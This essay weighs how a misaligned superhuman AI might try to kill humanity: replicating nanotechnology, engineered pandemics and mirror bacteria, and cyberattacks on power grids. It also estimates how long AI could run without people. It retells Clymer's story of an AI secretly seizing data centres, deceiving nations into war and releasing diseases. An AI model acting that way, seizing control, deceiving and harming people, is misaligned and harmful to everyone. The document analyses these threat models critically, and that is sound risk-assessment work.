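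The method placed a single pair of atoms successfully in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), and the hardest step the team reported worked 84% of the time. The team built an X from nine pairs and joined two pairs into a chain of four atoms. This shows that people can now build with carbon in this way, which the evidence in 2023 suggested nobody could do.

It is still very far from a machine that copies itself. The X contains 18 carbon atoms, and Freitas's smallest replicator would have about four million times as many. An AI building that replicator from pairs of atoms would need 35 million placements, and to have even odds of making no mistakes, it could fail on at most about one placement in 50 million. The best success rate Cowie's team achieved for any step was 97%, which would give about a 5% chance of getting a hundred placements right in a row. A replicator could probably tolerate some faults,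 and the company's researchers have removed stray silicon atoms as a first attempt at error correction. But the process is also slow, because the team moved the chip closer in tiny steps and took an image after each one. At a hypothetical rate of one pair an hour, a single tool would take 4,000 years to build the replicator.

An AI would therefore need a great many tools working at once, and Zyvex Labs warns that getting them to work in parallel would take at least as much work as developing the individual arm. The experiments also took place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269°C). Yudkowsky's machines would have to do similar chemistry in warm air, whose oxygen and water react readily with exposed carbon tools.

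### How much laboratory work an AI could skip

All of this evidence is about what people have achieved. titotal's sixty-year estimate assumes human researchers, and the review mainly considers how AI could help over the next decade or so, without any sudden leap in its abilities. Yudkowsky's claim is about an AI that could work out most of the chemistry by thinking and would need very few experiments.

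His favourite precedent is protein folding. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict a protein's shape without planet-sized computers, and then AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program, did it with ordinary ones. This is a good reason not to assume that a problem needs brute force. But AlphaFold 2 was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had determined in laboratories over half a century. Nobody has a comparable collection of results for building with diamond, so an AI would have to infer the rules from physics and related chemistry, or run the experiments itself.

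Protein design has also improved quickly. BindCraft, a program published in 2025, designs proteins that stick to a chosen target, and between 10% and 100% of its designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. This makes the first stage of Yudkowsky's scenario more plausible than it was in 2022. But designing proteins that stick to something is much easier than designing proteins that build something, and the tiny factory would need many different parts. Suppose it needed twenty new proteins and each design had a 50% chance of working. If the AI ordered one version of each and had a stranger mix them, the chance that all twenty worked would be about one in a million. If it ordered ten versions of each and tested them separately, it would almost certainly find a working version of every part, but that testing would require a proper laboratory and more than one person mixing proteins.

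The work at CBN Nano Technologies shows both the usefulness and the limits of calculation. When the silicon chip pulls away from the tool, the carbon pair stays with whichever side holds it more strongly. Cowie and colleagues calculated bond strengths of 5.200 electronvolts to the tool and 5.139 to the chip, a difference of about 1%, which suggested that the carbon would tend to stay on the tool. In the experiments, it nearly always went to the chip. A simulation of the whole movement correctly predicted this, but the researchers still relied on experiments to establish how often it happened.

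The company also wanted a tool that would do the reverse and pull silicon atoms off a surface. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the germanium tool was unreliable for this because it left its carbon behind on bare silicon about half the time. They calculated that a carbon atom would hold on more tightly than the germanium, so they replaced the germanium with carbon and also shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. The calculated difference between the bonds was about five times as large as the one Cowie's team had found, and here the theoretical prediction was correct.

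A superhuman AI could exploit this by choosing designs for which the calculations are conclusive, and it could run far more calculations than people do. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released the results of more than 100 million quantum-chemistry calculations to help researchers train AI models that reproduce such results thousands of times faster. But a model trained on approximate calculations also reproduces their errors, including in close calls that the original method gets wrong, and a machine with millions of atoms may contain many close calls. Such a model also would not reveal practical problems such as a diamond surface ruining microscope tips.

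In the debate that followed titotal's review, one participant who takes the danger from AI seriously imagined ten thousand of the best scientists trying to design working nanotechnology. They would have perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing power and practically no experiments. The participant put the scientists' chance of success at about 40%. That figure is only an intuition, but it shows that even someone who grants the AI almost unlimited thought can be uncertain whether it would succeed.

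If the AI can't design the nanotechnology by reasoning alone, the time depends mostly on how many experiments it must do one after another. If each round of designing, ordering, mixing and testing takes a week, 20 rounds would take under five months and 500 would take almost ten years. The AI could run many experiments at once, but not when it needs the result of one to plan the next. A failed experiment would delay the AI by only a week, unless the failures made someone suspicious.

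Growth within days is therefore the better-supported part of Yudkowsky's scenario, provided that such a machine can exist. Nobody knows whether a superhuman AI would need months or decades to produce the first one. An AI that could design it by thought alone would probably not be the first dangerous AI. Less capable systems would come earlier, and they would not have to invent a replicator, because biologists already know how to alter living cells and viruses.

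## Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tells a detailed story in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) about an AI that attacks people with engineered diseases. He calls it his "worst nightmare" and says it isn't a prediction. He wrote it at 22, had not studied biology in earnest since high school, and warns that his guesses are probably far off. The story is still useful because he gives dates for most of its stages.

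In Clymer's scenario, by March 2026 an AI called U3 does research at least 100 times as fast as human experts and has secretly taken over its developer's data centres. Copies of it also run in other countries. U3 spends about four months developing a mixture of diseases, including a mould built from mirror-image molecules. It also tricks the United States and China into a war so that they use up their missiles. Two weeks into the war, people in 30 cities fall ill. (Clymer dates this attack to June 2026, although the war starts in July.) Lockdowns fail, crops rot, and a fifth of the world's people die. By January 2027 only 3% are alive.

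That is about 240 million people, far more than the few thousand RAND thought could revive the species. Many of the survivors have filtered air but no food. U3's human recruits round them up, and U3 rebuilds industry with human labour until robots outnumber the workers in 2031. U3 could then kill everyone who is left, but it has kept "a grain of morality" and houses them under glass domes.

Humanity therefore does not go extinct in the story. If extinction had been U3's goal, U3 would have been ready to cause it about five years after taking over the data centres, and the epidemic would have taken up only about six months of that time. A reader commented below the story that 3% of humanity could not keep the necessary industry running, so U3 would soon stop working. Clymer tries to avoid this problem by having U3 stock secret bases with machines before the attack.

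### Designing a disease and testing it

Design can be much faster than testing. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Manufacturing and trials took most of the time in between. An attacker would not need a regulator's approval or care about side effects, but it would still need to know whether its weapon worked.

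Cells take days to grow, and animals can take days or weeks to fall ill, however many tests a laboratory runs at once. In Clymer's scenario, experiments that last for days are U3's biggest bottleneck, and it runs as many as it can in simulation. Animals are also an imperfect guide to how a disease will behave in people, so an AI could not be confident about how far a new disease would spread, or how many people it would kill, until people were catching it. If it guessed wrong, it would kill too few people and alert the survivors. Producing the pathogen would probably cause less delay, because in an epidemic the pathogen multiplies mostly inside infected people.

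By 2026, AI could do much of the intellectual work in biology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes the leading systems of May 2026 as able to analyse scientific material and help people plan multi-step scientific tasks, though unevenly. It warns that the same abilities may lower the barriers to harmful experiments. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems.

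Automated laboratories could also carry out some of the experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a laboratory run largely by robots. The model proposed experiments, the robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After more than 36,000 reactions, it had cut the cost of making a harmless test protein by 40%. But people still prepared the materials, loaded the machines and helped fix the procedures. The task also suited robots unusually well because it consisted of mixing small amounts of liquid and taking a standard measurement. Caring for animals or repairing an unfamiliar instrument is much harder to automate.

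Written advice doesn't fully replace tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. In a trial by the research organisation Active Site, 153 novices attempted basic laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI models from mid-2025 completed the core tasks, against about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial shows that knowing the right procedure wasn't enough to carry it out. But it is weak evidence about the limits of a superhuman AI, because the models of late 2026 are much stronger and a superhuman AI would presumably direct trained technicians.

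In Clymer's story, U3 relies on human laboratory workers, who follow instructions through earphones and believe that they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. One morning they find a ferret dead and covered in yellow mould. They conclude that something has gone horribly wrong, but none of them alerts the authorities. Real workers might not report it either, but every person an AI relies on could.

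### Why epidemics slow down

Suppose that an epidemic has a basic reproduction number of three, meaning that each infected person infects three others at the start. As people recover with immunity or die, fewer are left to infect. Once two-thirds of the population have caught the disease, each new case infects only one other person on average. The epidemic then starts to shrink, although people who are already ill continue to spread it. In the simplest standard model, it ends after infecting 94% of the population, which would leave about 480 million of the world's eight billion people uninfected.

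A more contagious disease would miss fewer people. With a reproduction number of ten, the same model leaves about 360,000 people uninfected. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has a reproduction number of roughly 12 to 18. At 15, the model leaves about 2,400 people uninfected. But the model assumes that any two people are equally likely to meet, wherever they live, and that people keep meeting as usual while others die around them. Both assumptions make the modeled epidemic larger than a real one would be.

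Some infected people would also survive. If the disease with a reproduction number of three killed 90% of the people who caught it, about 1.2 billion people would be left, most of whom would have recovered from it.

It is difficult for one disease to be very deadly, fast and hard to notice at once. Ebola kills about half of patients, but people mostly pass it on when they are visibly ill, so health workers can find and isolate them. The largest outbreak, in West Africa from 2014 to 2016, killed about 11,000 people. COVID-19 often spread before infected people had symptoms and infected most of the world's population within three years, but it killed well under 1% of them. HIV has infected around 90 million people since the early 1980s. Without treatment, it kills nearly everyone who has it, usually after about ten years.

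These examples are natural diseases, and natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill. A designed pathogen could start with a combination of traits that selection would not favour, but it would still evolve after its release. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains became dominant within a few years, because the rabbits they infected lived longer and had more time to infect others. The rabbits also became more resistant, and Australia still has many of them.

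A pathogen that is harder to detect can also spread more slowly. If an outbreak started with 100 cases and tripled in every round of infection, it would need about 17 rounds to reach eight billion people, ignoring the slowdown near the end. At one week per round, that would take four months. At two months per round, it would take almost three years, long enough for doctors to notice that something was wrong. A disease that spreads early but causes symptoms late, as COVID-19 did, would partly avoid this trade-off.

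Once people knew about the epidemic, some would cut themselves off, as RAND expected. In 1918 American Samoa kept out ships that might carry influenza and recorded no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population. Tuvalu, another Pacific island country, kept COVID-19 out of its communities until November 2022. People would have much more reason to isolate themselves from the disease Clymer describes. Defenders would also have AI to help them detect outbreaks and develop treatments, as Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin points out in arguing for better biological defence. A contagious disease could therefore reach most people within months and still never reach some communities.

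If several diseases spread at once and each killed 90% of the people the others had spared, three would leave 8 million people alive and six would leave 8,000. Hospitals would have to deal with all of the diseases together, and precautions against one might not stop another if they spread in different ways.

This calculation assumes that surviving one disease has no bearing on surviving another, but people on a remote island could escape all six for the same reason. If one person in a thousand lived somewhere that none of the diseases reached, eight million people would survive however many diseases the AI added. The epidemics would also hinder each other, because a disease that kills people or frightens them into staying at home leaves fewer people for the others to infect. More diseases would help an attacker much more against people who might recover than against people who are out of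 reach. The AI would also have to develop and test each disease.

### Bacteria that immune systems might miss

Clymer's mirror-image mould is meant to get around isolation. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would have all of these molecules reversed. They could not evolve from existing life because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, so someone would have to make them in a laboratory.

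In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had made creating such bacteria a long-term goal, and most had initially doubted that the danger was serious. They could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they did not predict this.

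The immune system recognises bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules. When its sensors bind to a familiar bacterial molecule, they activate other defences. Immune cells also cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies and direct other cells against the infection. A mirror molecule would fit most of the sensors badly, as a left hand fits a right-hand glove, and the enzymes that cut up proteins would work poorly on mirror ones. Even if the body could make antibodies that fit mirror bacteria, it might not receive the signals to produce enough of them.

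Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, compare mirror bacteria's evasion of the immune system to rare inherited disorders that disable one part of it. At least 40% of people with the two disorders they describe die despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. However, mirror bacteria would lack working versions of the toxins and other tools that ordinary pathogens use to attack the body. They would have to enter through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, as bacteria routinely do, and then multiply because the immune system failed to remove them. They would also probably grow slowly, since much of the available food would have the wrong handedness.

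The same mismatch would protect mirror bacteria outside the body. The viruses that kill enormous numbers of bacteria in nature could not reproduce inside a mirror cell, and the microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting one. Like humans, plants and other animals rely on the shapes of molecules to detect infection. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) therefore lists farming and the food supply among the things at risk.

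A village can avoid a disease that only people carry by turning travellers away, but that would not protect it from bacteria that lived in soil and water and infected wild animals. James Smith, who co-wrote the Science paper, told 80,000 Hours that it could be like living in a world where you might catch Ebola from trees, your pet cat or a carrot. Survivors would need clean air and water, and food that the bacteria could not infect, for as long as the bacteria remained outside. The bacteria would keep spreading even if the AI lost its electricity, just as greenhouse gases would keep heating the planet.

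Frogs provide some evidence that a disease of this kind can cause extinction. The chytrid fungus infects hundreds of amphibian species and can survive for a time in water. Some species carry it without dying, so it can keep infecting a vulnerable species even when very few members are left. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the fungus had contributed to the presumed extinction of 90 species. But those losses occurred over about half a century, and hundreds of other affected species declined without disappearing.

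Clymer's timing therefore looks much too fast for mirror life. His ferret dies overnight, whereas Cooper and Sweere describe bacteria that would grow slowly and cause harm as they accumulated. They think mirror bacteria could travel as quickly as ordinary bacteria, carried by people, animals and ocean currents, but would often fail to establish themselves where they arrived. The Science warning doesn't estimate how long global spread would take or how many people would survive. U3 also releases viruses and other diseases, which could cause many of the early deaths. The mirror organisms would matter more for the survivors, and might take years or decades to reach them all.

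Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria and thinks the bacteria would probably be less of a threat than drug-resistant pathogens, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). Andrew Ellington, another biochemist, argues that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones, as Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports.

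Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, agree that people would not be completely defenceless, because parts of the immune system can respond to mirror amino acids without first cutting proteins into pieces. They still think the risks far outweigh the benefits and would not want to rely on that partial response for survival. Cooper and Sweere similarly say that some antibiotics should work, but that antibiotics normally clear an infection with the immune system's help, and patients with severely weakened immunity can die despite strong antibiotics.

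No mirror bacterium exists yet, so nobody can settle this dispute by studying one. The doubts make a global catastrophe less certain and extinction even less so, because drugs and partial immunity could save people who would otherwise be among the last to die.

### How soon anyone could make mirror life

Adamala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which RAND published in November 2026, similarly says that scientists might create it in the next 10 to 30 years.

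*Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, notes that researchers can already make some of the parts of a mirror bacterium, including mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. They cannot yet make a working mirror ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins. A ribosome contains more than 50 proteins folded together with strands of RNA. No one has assembled a living bacterium, mirror or natural, entirely from non-living parts. Sebastian Oehm, who also signed the Science warning, told BBC Science Focus that scientists still lack the ingredients and the recipe.

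The warning changed what researchers were willing to do. Two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Scientists met again in Paris that June. Researchers still disagree about whether a mirror ribosome would be a useful tool or a step too far. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Japan where speakers also discussed possible benefits of mirror life, such as new drugs and materials.

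*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) argues that prevention has to work before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. It also warns that some scientists may try to create one anyway. A misaligned AI would not feel bound by the scientists' agreement, but if people never build mirror ribosomes or complete synthetic cells, the AI would have to do that work itself.

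The published forecasts concern human researchers, and *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay from December 2024, sets aside any large acceleration from AI. It estimates that creating mirror bacteria would take a decade with a massive, concentrated effort and several decades at the pace of research at that time. Clymer cites the decade estimate and has U3 finish in four months, about 30 times as fast. Whether an AI could do that depends, as with nanotechnology, on how much of the work consists of experiments that have to be done one after another. If those experiments took up a quarter of the decade, an AI that did everything else instantly would still need two and a half years, and if they took up a twentieth, it would need six months. It could match U3 only if they took up no more than about 3%, unless it could replace most of them with simulations or find a route that needed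 fewer. During those months or years, it would also need a working laboratory, deliveries and, with the automation of 2026, people who might ask what they were making.

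## Attacks on power, water and food systems

An AI could attack the world's power grids entirely through computers, without waiting for cells to grow or animals to fall ill, and without needing technicians who might ask questions. Axios lists a massive cyberattack on infrastructure among the routes to catastrophe that people fear. But losing electricity kills few people directly. Most deaths would come later, as people ran out of clean water, medicine and food, so the death toll would depend mainly on how long the power stayed off.

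### Attacks and outages in 2026

Cyberattacks have already had physical effects. Around 2010 a computer virus called Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and in December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Ukrainian engineers went to the substations, operated the equipment by hand, and restored power within about six hours.

AI has since made such break-ins easier. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The targets included federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators. But people still choose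 the targets and supervise the tools, according to the security news site ThreatRoundup (2026). The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been.

A series of outages in November also disrupted Microsoft services and several US agencies. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident. By early December, attackers had used AI to break into organisations that run infrastructure, but nobody had publicly shown an AI cutting off a region's electricity, let alone keeping it off for months. This is weak evidence about what a superhuman AI could do, because such an AI would not need a person to choose its targets.

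A worldwide blackout would take much more work than any of these attacks because the world has no single grid. An industry official told the US Senate in 2016 that about 1,900 entities make up the American bulk power system alone, according to *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019). The AI would have to disable thousands of systems with different equipment and owners before operators elsewhere could disconnect theirs. It might use many copies of itself, but nobody knows how long the preparation would take.

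### From the first hours to the next harvest

If the AI cut off power everywhere, trains, lifts and card payments would stop at once. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, millions of people could not travel by train, pay by card or get to work (Euronews, 2025). Most mobile phone masts have batteries that last a few hours. Petrol stations would be unable to pump fuel, and taps would run dry first in tall buildings and on high ground, where water has to be pumped.

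Over the next few days, hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges would use up the diesel for their backup generators. Tankers could not easily refill them because the fuel depots would have lost power too. People who depend on ventilators or dialysis would be among the first to die. TCRH's *Blackout* describes farmers unable to run their milking machines, warehouses unable to keep food cold, and sewage systems that stop working. An average American city has about three days' food. People can survive for weeks without food but only a few days without water, so many would drink from rivers and ponds. That would keep most of them alive at first, but some would catch diseases such as cholera and dysentery.

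A few weeks into a blackout, people with diabetes run out of insulin, and cities may be unable to bring in food that is still available in the surrounding countryside. *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2023), by the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, describes outages that last several weeks to months, affect tens of millions of people and exhaust the help that utilities and regions can give one another. In a worldwide blackout, there would be no unaffected country to send crews, fuel or grain. The German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that preventing "a collapse of all of society" would be nearly impossible in a long and widespread outage.

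The effect on farming would take longest to appear. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* models what would happen to corn, rice, soybean and wheat harvests if industry stopped worldwide. Farmers could still use their tractors in the first year, because existing diesel stocks would last about a year if farms had priority. But they would have only about 12% of the usual nitrogen fertiliser and no electric pumps for irrigation, and yields would fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop. From the second year, with the fuel and fertiliser gone, yields would be 35–48% below normal, and parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%.

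World food reserves usually last four to seven months. A blackout just before a harvest would therefore be much less deadly than one just after planting, if people could still gather and transport the crop.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

The widely repeated claim that a year without electricity would kill 90% of Americans traces back to a novel, *One Second After*. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett, who had read it before publication, described it at a hearing in July 2008. In the novel, a nuclear weapon explodes high above the United States and produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that wrecks electronics and power grids, and 90% of Americans are dead a year later.

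Bartlett asked William Graham, who chaired a commission on this threat, whether the story was realistic. Graham replied that the figure was "in the correct range", according to the hearing transcript, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (House Committee on Armed Services, 2009). He added that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure. He reasoned that 10% would be 30 million people, probably about as many as could survive in a basically rural economy.

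Later witnesses left out the uncertainty. In *Electromagnetic Pulse*, Pry (2014) told another House hearing that such a pulse or a great solar storm "could kill 9 of 10 Americans". According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that there were two estimates of the death toll, two-thirds and 90% of the population, and pointed to the commission's 2008 report. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes another speaker, Wood, who gave the commission's estimate as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". Tens of millions could be as little as a tenth of the population.

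*An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, a review of the published evidence, found no model behind the 90% figure. Graham's argument for it is also weak, because the 30 million or so people living in the United States in 1860 were not the most it could feed. By 1910 it had 92 million people and was exporting grain, although hardly any of its farms had electricity. Those farmers did have railways, coal, and millions of horses and mules, none of which modern Americans could replace quickly. The 90% figure is therefore a guess, though it could still be right for a badly handled year-long blackout.

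### Deaths in real blackouts

Most large blackouts end within days. New York City was without power for 26 hours in 1977, and the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada lasted 48 hours, according to *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022). The Washington Times (2017) reported that the 2003 blackout affected 50 million people and contributed to at least 11 deaths. That count is probably too low, because Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that New York City alone had about 90 more deaths than it would have had without the blackout.

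The closest real example of a long, widespread outage is Puerto Rico's blackout after Hurricane Maria. The storm knocked out the island's whole grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February. That is about 0.09% of the population, a thousandth of the share who die in the novel, and it includes people killed by the storm itself. But ships and aircraft kept bringing food, fuel and generators from places that still had power. A worldwide blackout would be far worse because that help would not exist.

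*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of longer outages using a model that links the grid to fuel, the internet, transport and workers. The researchers checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. If a cyberattack severely damaged the American grid but engineers repaired it within weeks or months, people would eat much less, though there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if food were shared fairly. A year-long recovery from an electromagnetic pulse could cause famine. An AI that wanted to kill a large share of the population this way would therefore have to keep the power off for many months.

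### Feeding people without industry

Even a permanent loss of industry might leave enough farmland to feed everyone. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues assume that farming would fall back to its productivity before the Industrial Revolution, about 60% below the present level. The world currently grows about 3.8 billion tonnes of food a year, measured as dry carbohydrate, and people eat about 1.5 billion tonnes. Most of the rest is waste, animal feed or biofuel. A 60% fall would leave about as much as people eat now. If people stopped feeding edible crops to animals and halved the waste, Cole and colleagues calculate that the harvest could meet 115% of human needs.

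If tractors stopped working, cattle might be able to pull the ploughs. The world has about 1.4 billion cattle, or one for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, whereas a preindustrial farm typically had one draft animal for every 7.4 hectares. Many of today's cattle are dairy cows with no training for the work, but there might be enough cattle to make up for poor performance.

However, the food would be in the wrong places. North America could grow about 5,500 kilocalories per person per day, more than twice what people need, while Europe could grow only 1,300 and Africa 1,800. Cole and colleagues propose moving 440 million people, mostly to North America, in wind-powered ships. They say they are describing what is technically possible and leave economics and politics for later work. This is a major omission, because starving people would have to organise the largest migration in history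 without telephones.

The North American figure also counts against the 90% claim. If Americans starved, it would be because they needed months to make tools, learn to farm by hand, and get food to the cities or move people out of them, not because they lacked land. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* assumes that farmers still receive supplies and that some food distribution continues. Its yield figures therefore leave out food failing to reach people, which might kill the most. The paper also leaves out seed shortages, which would hit corn especially hard because most farmers buy new hybrid seed rather than saving their own.

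Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) found in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* that nearly everyone could still get water, sanitation, shelter and other basics in the short and medium term. Like the food study, this describes what people could do if they cooperated, and billions might die if they did not.

### Why so many would survive

If the 90% figure were right and applied worldwide, about 800 million people would survive, roughly the world's population in 1750, when nobody had an electricity supply.

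Many of the people who depend least on electricity would survive. Around 700 million people have no electricity at home. Most of them live in rural Africa, and many grow much of their own food. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* projects the smallest fall in yields for Africa, about 26%, because farmers there use little machinery or fertiliser. Africa would not be safe, since it imports grain and, by Cole and colleagues' estimate, has less than two months of food in storage. But a village that grows its own maize, fetches water from a well and cooks over wood would lose much less than a city, and an AI could not reach it by cyberattack.

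People would start repairing the grid within hours. If the AI had only switched equipment off, the main difficulty would be a "black start", which means restarting a grid without power from any working station. TCRH estimates that this takes days or weeks. Replacing broken equipment would take longer. In normal times, a large American-made transformer arrives 12 to 24 months after the order, and an imported one can take nearly three years. The factories that make transformers would also have no power, so engineers would have to begin by restoring power to small areas around whatever hydroelectric dams and other plants still worked.

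Sienicki and Sienicki point out that spare equipment, technical expertise, alternative suppliers and fallback procedures can stop a severe disruption from becoming a global catastrophe. A superhuman AI could deliberately target these defences, and it could attack each repaired grid again. But engineers who understood what was happening could disconnect their plants from computer networks and run them by hand, as the Ukrainians did. A cyberattack also can't reach a diesel generator or a solar panel that has no network connection. To keep the power off everywhere for years, the AI would need robots or human allies to physically destroy this equipment.

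A blackout could do more harm during an epidemic. Hospitals would lose power, vaccine factories would stop, and some of the engineers who could repair the grid would be dead. But fewer people would travel and spread the disease, and the communities most likely to escape infection are often those that depend least on the grid.

### The AI's own electricity

Data centres use the same grids as everyone else. Most have diesel generators, but these typically run for only a day or two without refuelling. An AI that disabled electricity everywhere would therefore shut itself down within days unless it had already built a power supply that ran without people.

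The AI could instead spare the grids it used, but it would then also have to spare the power stations, the pipelines that fuelled them, the waterworks that cooled them, the workers who ran all this, and food for the workers and their families. If that took a region of a million people, the AI would be preserving hundreds of times as many as the few thousand that RAND thought could revive the species. People outside could easily find the region by seeing where the lights were still on, and anyone who suspected an AI could try to cut the power lines to its data centres.

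An AI that did not care about its own survival could black out the whole world, but once its data centres lost power, it could no longer undo engineers' repairs to the grid.

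## What AI systems still need people for

An AI that blacked out the world would lose its own electricity within days, and it depends on people for more than electricity. AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, discusses this dependence in the essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). The essay responds to Yudkowsky's remark that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead at once, and points out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, nobody would run the power stations, repair the data centres or make new chips.

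None of the attacks described so far would kill everyone at once, but imagining that one did shows how long machines could run without people, and therefore how much an AI would have to build before it could attack and still keep running.

### How long the electricity would last

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, by a power engineer who writes under the name Una, estimates how long North American power plants would run without people. In coal plants, workers use bulldozers to push coal onto a conveyor that fills bunkers inside the plant, and full bunkers hold enough for roughly 8 to 24 hours. Somebody also has to deal with a critical alarm in the control room every one to three hours. Una therefore expected many unattended coal plants to shut down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas plants would last one to three days, until the pressure in their pipelines fell. Nuclear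 plants might last up to a week, and hydroelectric plants days or weeks.

The grid would fail before its most reliable plants, because each plant that shuts down disturbs the rest. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours and that only a few sites would still have it after a week. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also expects plants that burn fossil fuels to shut down within a day.

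Una's estimate dates from when coal produced about 51% of American electricity. Coal now produces less than a fifth. Gas, wind and solar power have replaced most of it and need less attention, so the grid might last somewhat longer today. However, most wind and solar farms shut down automatically when the grid around them fails.

More importantly, these estimates assume that nobody is in the control room, but a superhuman AI could already have access to the control systems and respond to alarms itself. Una also says that human operators with some warning could cut off whole districts, ignore minor alarms, and form "islands" in which a few reliable plants supply a small area. An AI could do much of this by computer. Hydroelectric plants could run until an essential part broke, because rain refills their reservoirs. Nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more before they needed refuelling.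 Coal plants usually have enough coal in the yard for 45 to 60 days, but the AI would need robots to drive the bulldozers that move it.

A misaligned AI could run on a small share of the world's power stations. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that all the world's AI chips together needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State can generate almost seven gigawatts. An AI that had prepared for everyone's death could probably keep some data centres running for months if they were connected to the right dams. Eventually a storm would bring down a power line or a cooling pump would fail, and a person or a robot would have to repair it.

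### How long the chips would last

AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports that the investor Michael Burry and the Princeton researcher Mihir Kshirsagar consider two or three years realistic. But they are mainly concerned with how long a chip stays profitable. As Kshirsagar explains in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a data centre with a limited power supply may do better to replace working chips with newer ones that do more with the same electricity. An AI with no customers could keep the old chips as spares.

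Chips can keep working for well over three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced a popular version of the three-year limit to an anonymous investor's post that quoted an unnamed Google employee. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips still working at full load. Goedecke also looked at Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Over 95% of the GPUs in its best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from above 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses records from the whole machine and finds that 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs (22%) had one of two serious kinds of failure while Titan was in service.

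Newer chips run hotter and may fail more often. Gulf News cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. At that rate, without repairs, about half the chips would be left after seven years, 39% after ten, 15% after twenty and 6% after thirty. AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years is therefore closer to the time it would take for half the chips to fail than for all of them to fail.

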